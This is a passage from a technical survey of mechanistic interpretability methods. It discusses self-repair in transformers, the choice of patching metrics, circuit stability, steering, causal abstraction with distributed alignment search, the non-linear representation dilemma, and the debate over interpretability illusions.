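### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were a result of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the logit of the predicted token, with how much the logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the predicted token's logit lowered it less.

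In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

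Some of this compensation occurs without spare components. Before computing its logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step. Another part comes from components that normally oppose the prediction. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of self-repair in the indirect object task. These heads suppress names that the model is already predicting, so they suppress less once the name movers are removed.

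Ordinary ablation can miss backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when each component is measured only in the intact model. Their method ablates every head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. On GPT-2 Small, it separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

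Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They studied four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict. They used a scale, λ, on which 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. For 68 of the units, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

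contribution = *b* + *g*λ

Suppose that *b* is 0.5 and *g* is −0.5. In the normal run, the unit contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and looks irrelevant. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5, and at λ = −1 it contributes 1. The unit appears to have started contributing, but it follows the same rule throughout. Seven of the ten testable heads in the indirect object circuit also behaved this way.

A single ablation can't distinguish "backup" from "counterweight", which are different functional roles, because it gives only one point on the response curve. The straight-line response favours the counterweight explanation, at least within the range that ordinary inputs produce. In larger models, Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation on only one task, with single-token answers, so it may not explain self-repair in general.

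### Metrics, replacement values and samples

The patch in the earlier example had an effect of 0.5. Other measures give the same patch different scores, calculated here as if "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers.

| Measure | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "Rome" | 12% | 73% | 98% | 0.71 |
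| "Rome" ranked first (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploratory work, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and their contributions to the logits also roughly add up. But a patch can raise the logit difference from −2 to 0, an effect of 0.33, just by damaging the model until it gives both cities equal logits, without restoring any information about the Colosseum. Checking each answer's logit separately would reveal this.

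Replacement values can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that one of Ahmad and colleagues' neurons has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 2. Setting the activation to zero pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would, rather than just removing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but it can overshoot for an individual pair whose midpoint is far from the mean.

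Results also depend on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact patching effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small, one input at a time. The effects typically varied across inputs by about half their average size. Exact calculation is too slow for large models, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. In this study, those estimates often varied by more than their average size.

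Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each data set, with replacement, and used each sample to search for a circuit. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits varied, with an average index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799.

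Analysts' choices mattered even more in some cases. On a task about comparing years, two ways of averaging and replacing activations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so accuracy was almost no basis for choosing between them. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8.

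Better estimates and larger samples would remove some of this instability, but the rest may come from the networks themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the main difficulty for causal methods is overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. The simplest case is an OR gate with both inputs on, where more data would not single out one input as the true cause because each is enough to produce the output.

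Benchmarks have begun to compare methods under common conditions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers four tasks and five models. One part scores circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes. The best methods in this part either estimated each component's effect or trained a mask to decide which components to keep. The other part tests whether methods can find the activations that carry a given variable. The best method in this part learns the alignment between the variable and the activations from labelled examples, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

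*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition later that year, which used the same benchmark, improved the circuit scores by combining several methods and by discarding components whose contributions were unstable. Both steps should help if much of the variation is noise. However, these scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, and the two circuits that share three connections would score about equally well.

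### Localisation and editing

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To locate a fact, they added random noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", and restored the clean activations of a few MLP layers at a time. They scored each layer by its normalised effect on the probability of the correct answer. They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would give a false answer, and measured how well the edit worked.

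Where a fact appeared to be stored did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with the ROME method, the correlation between the patching effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success rate was at least 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the finding held when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The patching effect then explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit at another layer can override it. Patching and editing therefore test different things, and a successful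 edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Steering

Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Researchers choose a direction *v* and a strength α, and replace the activations *h* with

*h* + α*v*

Researchers often obtain the vector *v* by averaging the activations on examples that have a property, such as truthful answers, and subtracting the average on examples that lack it. If adding *v* makes the model's answers more truthful, that alone does not establish that the model represents truthfulness where *v* was added.

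Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated truthful from untruthful answers, then steered the model at those heads. This worked much better than steering at 16 random heads, but that may not mean the chosen heads were special. They used the same activations to choose the heads and to set the steering directions, so the directions at the random heads may have been poor.

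To remove this difference, Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Edits at the random heads were often as effective as edits at the chosen ones, and both came close to training the model for truthfulness without restricting which heads could change. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads worked as well as full training, and probes had performed well on none of them.

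Successful steering shows that changing the activations at one place can make later layers produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the network makes the same change when it produces the behaviour unaided, or that this is the only place where a change would work. A trained edit is especially weak evidence of how the network normally works, because training can create an effect that wasn't there before. A fixed direction taken from ordinary activations is less able to create a new effect, particularly at strengths that ordinary inputs also reach. Patching only a subspace of the activations can also mislead, because it can produce effects through pathways that are normally inactive.

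Steering is more convincing when the expected result is specific. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board made its predictions match the legal moves on the new board, and this worked across many boards. Few accidental changes could do that, whereas there may be many ways to make a chatbot's answers more truthful. Even a specific effect can fail to settle the functional role, as with the imagined unit that makes French words more likely.

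## Evidence from matching a network to a hypothesised algorithm

Researchers can predict the results of interventions much more specifically by writing down a complete algorithm for a task. They then check whether changing the network's activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. If all the effects match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Because each variable has a definite place in the algorithm, a match can be strong evidence of functional role, but only if there are limits on which activations researchers can choose to stand for each variable. Without such limits, almost any algorithm can match almost any network.

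### One swap in an algorithm and in a network

The standard example is a task with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The correct output is the truth value of

(*a* = *b*) = (*c* = *d*)

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task computes two intermediate variables, *L* (whether *a* = *b*) and *R* (whether *c* = *d*), and then checks whether *L* and *R* are the same.

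An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets a variable to the value it has on another input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6, 6). On the base, *L* is true and *R* is false. On the source, *L* is false and *R* is true. The output is false in both cases. If *L* takes its source value and *R* keeps its base value, both are false and the output changes to true. Neither input gives this output by itself, so a network can't pass the test by repeating its answer to either of them.

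The same swap works in a small hand-built network, adapted here from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Its first layer has four units:

*u*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*), *u*₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*), *u*₃ = ReLU(*c* − *d*), *u*₄ = ReLU(*d* − *c*)

The sum *p* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ is the size of the difference between *a* and *b*, and *q* = *u*₃ + *u*₄ is the size of the difference between *c* and *d*. Later layers compute the score |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), and the network outputs "true" if the score is zero or less. This works unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. An alignment map specifies which activations stand for which variable. Here it assigns *u*₁ and *u*₂ to *L*, which is true when both are zero, and *u*₃ and *u*₄ to *R*.

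| Run | *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, *u*₄ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 2, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source (4, 5, 6, 6) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base, with *u*₁ and *u*₂ from the source | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1.98 | true |

Swaps can also rule out other algorithms. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ stored the number *a* itself, and the network compared it with *b* later, a swap with (1, 2, 6, 6) as the source would change nothing, because *a* is 1 in both inputs. The swap actually sets *u*₁ and *u*₂ to 0 and 1, and the output becomes "true", as expected under the first algorithm.

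Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment divides the network's activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a group to ignore. It also includes a function that translates each group's activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

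translation(network after *i*) = algorithm after the intervention that matches *i*

The permitted interventions are usually swaps, because the translation may be undefined for activations that no input produces. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely the two sides agree:

IIA = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's predicted output / all swaps tested

A score of 100% on every possible swap would establish the abstraction. Geiger and colleagues tested every swap in a larger hand-built network whose four inputs could each be one of three shapes. That gives 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and separate sources for *L* and *R*. Researchers can test only a sample of the possible swaps in language models.

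### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, *L* and *R* rarely have neurons of their own. Suppose two activations carry both variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

*h*₁ = 0.8*L* + 0.6*R*
*h*₂ = −0.6*L* + 0.8*R*

The base from the earlier example gives (0.8, −0.6) and the source gives (0.6, 0.8). After the swap, both variables should be false, which corresponds to (0, 0). Copying *h*₁ alone from the source gives (0.6, −0.6) instead, which corresponds to *L* = 0.84 and *R* = −0.12. The swap has changed both variables and set neither correctly. Rotating the activations first solves this:

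*z*₁ = 0.8*h*₁ − 0.6*h*₂ = *L*
*z*₂ = 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂ = *R*

The base is now (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying *z*₁ from the source into the base gives (0, 0), and rotating back gives the correct activations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such a rotation by training. Earlier researchers had tried out hand-picked alignments one at a time. DAS works as follows:

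1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Freeze the network's weights and start with any orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects activations without stretching them.
3. Pick a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variable set to its source value, and record the output *y*.
4. Run the network on both inputs and compute *z* = *Qh* for each. Copy the variable's coordinates from the source's *z* to the base's, and multiply by *Q*⁻¹ to rotate back.
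5. Let the network continue from the altered activations, and adjust *Q* to raise the probability of *y*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, then measure IIA on new pairs.

Training minimises the sum of −log *p*(*y*) over the sampled swaps, where *p*(*y*) is the probability the network assigns to the algorithm's output after the swap. On the equality task, DAS found a rotation that aligned the two-variable algorithm with a trained network, although no assignment of whole neurons had worked. Choosing the number of coordinates can be laborious, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns this number.

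DAS trains the map on the same outputs that count as success, so the map might create an effect instead of finding one, as a trained steering edit might. A rotation has limited freedom to do this because it can only change which directions the experimenters swap. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes DAS with any learnable invertible map.

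### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom can make causal abstraction uninformative. If a network meets five conditions, then for any algorithm that performs its task, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly for every swap between possible inputs.

| Assumption | Use in the proof |
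|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, as texts are. | Each layer has only countably many activation vectors to label, which leaves plenty of others free. |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. | The activations at any layer identify the input. |
| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, without a tie. | Suitable activations exist for whatever the algorithm predicts after a swap. |
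| The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a matching order, and a spare one in every layer. | Each variable gets its own coordinate, and the spare coordinates keep the remaining information. |
| The network solves the task. | The outputs match when there is no swap. |

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. It labels each activation vector that can occur so that any single coordinate identifies the whole vector. There are enough real numbers to do this because the vectors are countable. Since the activations also identify the input, a lookup table can convert any coordinate into *L*, *a* or any other variable an algorithm might use.

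Suppose the base (1, 1, 2, 3) has the label 17 on all three coordinates of a small layer, and the source (4, 5, 6, 6) has the label 42. (The proof doesn't require equal coordinates, but they simplify the example.) The first coordinate stands for *L*. Copying it from the source gives (42, 17, 17), a combination that no unaltered run produces, so the inverse map can send it to any activations not already in use. Since 42 identifies the source, where *L* is false, and 17 identifies the base, where *R* is false, the algorithm predicts "true", and the inverse map sends the combination to activations that make the network output "true". Small changes to those activations leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many to choose from, enough for all the combinations that swaps can create.

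In this construction, the map carries out the entire algorithm. The network only has to preserve its input, answer correctly without intervention, and be able to produce each output. Replacing *L* with the variable of a competing algorithm would change the lookup table but not the network.

The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations if its numbers have unlimited precision, although real computers round their numbers. The proof does not guarantee that training could find the map or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting.

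They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, a perfect match is uninformative. Researchers debating how complex a probe may be faced the same trade-off and never agreed on a rule.

### What happens in practice

To test how much the theorem matters in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that swaps individual neurons, an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and a reversible non-linear neural network. They first trained an MLP with three layers of 16 units to over 99% accuracy on the equality task. IIA for *L* and *R* was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps, but fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps. The linear result alone might suggest that the network no longer kept the two variables separate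 in that layer. On an MLP with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

A second task had a known answer. The correct output was

((*a* = *b*) and (*c* = *d*)) or ((*c* = *d*) and (*e* = *f*))

One algorithm computes the two "and" clauses and then combines them. Another computes whether *c* = *d* and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, and then requires both to be true. The two algorithms give the same output on every input. Sutter and colleagues trained one network for each algorithm, forcing particular neurons in the second layer to behave like the algorithm's variables.

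| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear map, that algorithm | Linear map, the rival | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" clauses | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| One pair, and either of the others | about 100% | about 65% | 100% for both |

The linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, and the non-linear maps could not. But the test suits linear maps, because the training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. It doesn't show how well linear maps would work on a network that had learned a non-linear code without being trained to.

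The largest experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size.

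A random model that fails a task can't be running an algorithm that solves it. The perfect score is possible because IIA depends on which swaps the experimenters test. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing under any invertible map, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. A test made up only of such pairs would measure the model's accuracy. Reporting that accuracy beside IIA is therefore a minimum precaution.

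On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including long before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues say these results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

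One algorithm stores a copy of *a* and compares it with *b* only in the final step. On the trained MLP, IIA for this algorithm stayed around 50% with every map, about what guessing achieves with two possible outputs. The activations did contain the information, since no two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs produced the same activations. The non-linear map matched the algorithm on over 99% of swaps when it had only 1,000 to memorise, but with 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even on the swaps used for training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to fit the complicated function that the theorem requires.

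Their measurements suggest that the map failed on *a* because the network had largely compressed that variable away, pushing together inputs that the task did not require it to distinguish. In the network's first layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same values of *L* and *R* was about 19 times closer together than the closest pair with different values, compared with about twice as close in the raw inputs. A non-linear map of limited size is therefore not completely permissive, though it matched the network to both algorithms in the task with the known answer.

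### Requiring the map to generalise

A map that contains a lookup table should fail on inputs missing from the table. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new, but their names had appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model using test names that had not appeared in training. No map, however complex, could then align the algorithm with the random model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored fairly high.

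This is the best evidence that a sensible test can separate real matches from empty ones, although it comes from one task and one model. It also shows that ordinary held-out data is too weak a test. The MLP inputs were lists of random decimal numbers, so almost every test input was new, yet non-linear maps still matched random networks on most swaps and could not distinguish the two rival algorithms. A stronger test needs inputs that differ from the training inputs in a way that would defeat the shortcut the map might be using. A control task serves a similar purpose for a probe. Even then, two algorithms that rely on the same distinctions may both generalise.

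### Causal abstraction as an account of explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction without denying the theorem. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system runs almost any program. A common reply was that the system must match the program's causes and effects as well as its sequence of states. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping between system and program is unrestricted.

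They nevertheless accept a match under any invertible map as a minimal definition of implementing an algorithm. They reason that explaining something causally means being able to say what would happen if it were different, and that the map makes this possible. For any change to the algorithm's variables, the map specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect. It also lets an experimenter change one variable without changing the others.

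Their example of an odd but valid match is a circuit that computes *L* and, separately, the final answer, but has no part for *R*. Because *R* is true exactly when *L* and the answer are the same, a map can define *R* from those two and describe the circuit as computing *L* and *R*. Under this description, setting *L* to true requires the experimenter to fix the part that computes *L* and also rewire the part that computes the answer so that it depends only on whether *c* = *d*. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that it does implement the algorithm, but that saying so explains little.

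In their view, such a claim is explanatory because it predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and does it by computing *L* and *R*, the child should also manage with up and down arrows. This works only if the arrows lead to the right values of the same internal variables, which is unlikely if the map relies on quantities unrelated to how the system works. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task, including some where other prediction methods could fail.

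They also point out that the maps in the theorem are hard to find. They say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but this is true only for the algorithm that copies *a*. Reversible networks readily learned the other alignments, including some with random models.

This defence leaves the main problem for identifying features unsolved, because a variable can have exactly the right causal role under some map without being a part that the network uses in any ordinary sense. Researchers must then rely on the demand for prediction to exclude artificial maps, and that demand depends on which new inputs they care about. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this and expect the right restrictions on maps to vary between kinds of system and task.

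### Is linearity a justified restriction?

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the map may stretch activations, because many maps can connect the same two models. The main argument for linear maps is the same as for linear probes. Later layers could easily extract the same variable, so a linear map is close to something the network itself could do. But networks may also be able to extract variables that are encoded non-linearly.

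In at least one case they do. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024) on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a scale. If the scales for three positions were 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence A, B, A would become

1**A** + 0.1**B** + 0.01**A** = 1.01**A** + 0.1**B**

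where **A** and **B** are the two symbols' directions. The amount of **A** depends on both the first position and the third, so there is no subspace that belongs to the third position alone. A rotation can't isolate what the network stores there, however well it is trained.

Other apparent counterexamples are compatible with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday, three sevenths of the way round the circle, is at (−0.90, 0.43), copying only the first coordinate from Thursday to Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which does not correspond to any day. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday, and DAS can do this if researchers assign two coordinates to the variable.

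Whether a code seems linear also depends on the variable. In Othello-GPT, for example, the code for discs seems non-linear if the variable is a disc's colour, but linear if it is whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Apparent non-linearity can therefore mean that researchers have chosen the wrong variable. But anyone committed to linearity can always dismiss a non-linear result by suggesting that the right variable hasn't been found yet.

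Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This is weaker support for linearity than it seems, because the common methods look only for linear features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains that DAS, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, all calculate a feature's value by projecting activations onto a line. The long record of successes with these methods is good evidence that many variables are linear, but it can't show how many others the methods have missed.

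Linearity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but it needs testing for each variable. If a linear map succeeds on systematically new inputs and fails on a random network, that is good evidence that the trained network represents the variable in that subspace. When a linear map fails, as in the third layer of the equality network, the variable may be absent or may have a non-linear code. A non-linear map's success there doesn't show which is true, because the same kind of map also succeeds on networks that have learned nothing.

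## Interventions that produce effects the network does not

Even patching a single direction can produce exactly the expected change in output through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Allowing only linear maps therefore does not guarantee that an intervention reveals how a network works.

### A dormant pathway in a three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem with a network that copies its input, a number *x*. It computes three hidden activations and outputs a weighted sum of them:

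*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)
output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Only the third unit carries *x* to the output. The first unit also holds *x*, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it were active.

Patching along a direction changes the base activations until their projection onto that direction equals the source's, and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If *v* is a vector of length 1, then

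patched = base + (*v* · source − *v* · base) *v*

Suppose the base is *x* = 1, the source is *x* = 5, and *v* is (1, 1, 0) divided by √2. The two projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations.

| Copied from the run with *x* = 5 | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
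| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) carries *x* as well as the third unit does, judged by the effect of patching on the output, but the two units it combines have no effect when patched separately. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and adds half of it to the second, which is otherwise always zero.

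Makelov and colleagues expect to find illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and a later component that reads it, for two reasons. First, the neurons' activations will usually vary with the feature, including along dimensions that have no effect on anything later. In GPT-2 Small, there are at least 2,304 such dimensions, because each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the stream. Second, some combination of neurons could write to the stream in the direction that later layers read, even if the layer never does so on ordinary inputs.

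### The same effect in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the indirect object task. In the known circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and name movers in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, and the original circuit analysis found it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

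They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A patch that removes 100% leaves the model with no preference between the names on average, and one that removes more than 100% makes it prefer the wrong name.

| Patched activations | MLP: logit difference removed | MLP: answers changed | Stream: logit difference removed | Stream: answers changed |
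|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name, while copying one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. The problem persisted when the method used 100 dimensions instead of one. The patch then removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% once the connected and disconnected parts could no longer interact.

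The most informative control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. A direction learned in this random layer had a larger effect than the one learned in the real layer, so the effect depends on the layer's position rather than its trained weights.

The evidence for the residual stream direction was much stronger. Removing the part that the name movers cannot read barely changed its effect, and output along the direction varied with the order of the names only in the heads that the circuit analysis had already identified as the source of the signal.

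Dormant pathways may also explain why Hase and colleagues could often edit a fact in layers where it does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention hardly raised the probability of the new answer.

### Illusion or discovery?

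Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing a direction's disconnected part is a poor test, because a network's natural activations usually vary along disconnected dimensions too, and a faithful direction may include some of that variation.

Wu and colleagues give the example of the toy network's third unit, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is faithful. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. They calculate that patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

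The patching formula requires rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, which this calculation does not do. Rescaling removes the shortfall, because the patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say it would make the shortfall larger. Their conclusion about the toy network still holds, but for a different reason. After rescaling, the connected part of (1, 1, 0) is exactly the same direction as (0, 0.4, 0.2), so the supposedly illusory direction also passes the test. The test can't distinguish the two because the network outputs a single number, which leaves only one connected direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP has 768 connected dimensions.

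Wu and colleagues also propose a different standard of success, under which an algorithm explains a network to the extent that researchers can use it to predict and control the network's behavior under interventions. They measure this by IIA. By this standard, an accuracy of 4.2% means that DAS found nothing in the MLP, so there is no apparent success to call illusory. Their own experiments gave accuracies of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

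They distrust the logit difference because it can change without affecting the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the logit difference without changing anything that matters. The effect in GPT-2 Small was larger than in that example. The average logit difference was about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it is a shift of roughly 1.5. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads signal name order, so a single component could contribute a lot without changing the answer on its own.

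Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply make the model return the source's answer, an uninteresting algorithm that many directions could match.

The two groups agree about most of the facts, including where GPT-2 Small represents the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues think an explanation has to describe the pathway that produces the behaviour on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues disagree, and think one network can have several correct explanations, provided that each predicts the results of the interventions. They also think a well-supported case of this kind would reveal hidden causal structure.

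In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. One can therefore say either that the first two units do nothing or that they contain two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's coordinates makes (1, 1, 0) look like the direction that ordinarily carries *x*. But they argue that a similar rotation in a language model would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream, which seem to have different functions. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

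Wu and colleagues' standard may be enough if the aim is to control the model. Showing that a unit has a functional role requires more, because that role is what the unit does when nobody intervenes. The experiment with random weights is strong evidence against the MLP direction having such a role, since a layer that had learned nothing provided an equally good direction.

### Activations that never occur naturally

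An unnatural state is not enough to discredit an intervention. The toy network's natural states all have the form (*x*, 0, *x*), which makes the patched state (3, 2, 1) suspicious. But patching the third unit also produces an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), and that intervention is faithful.

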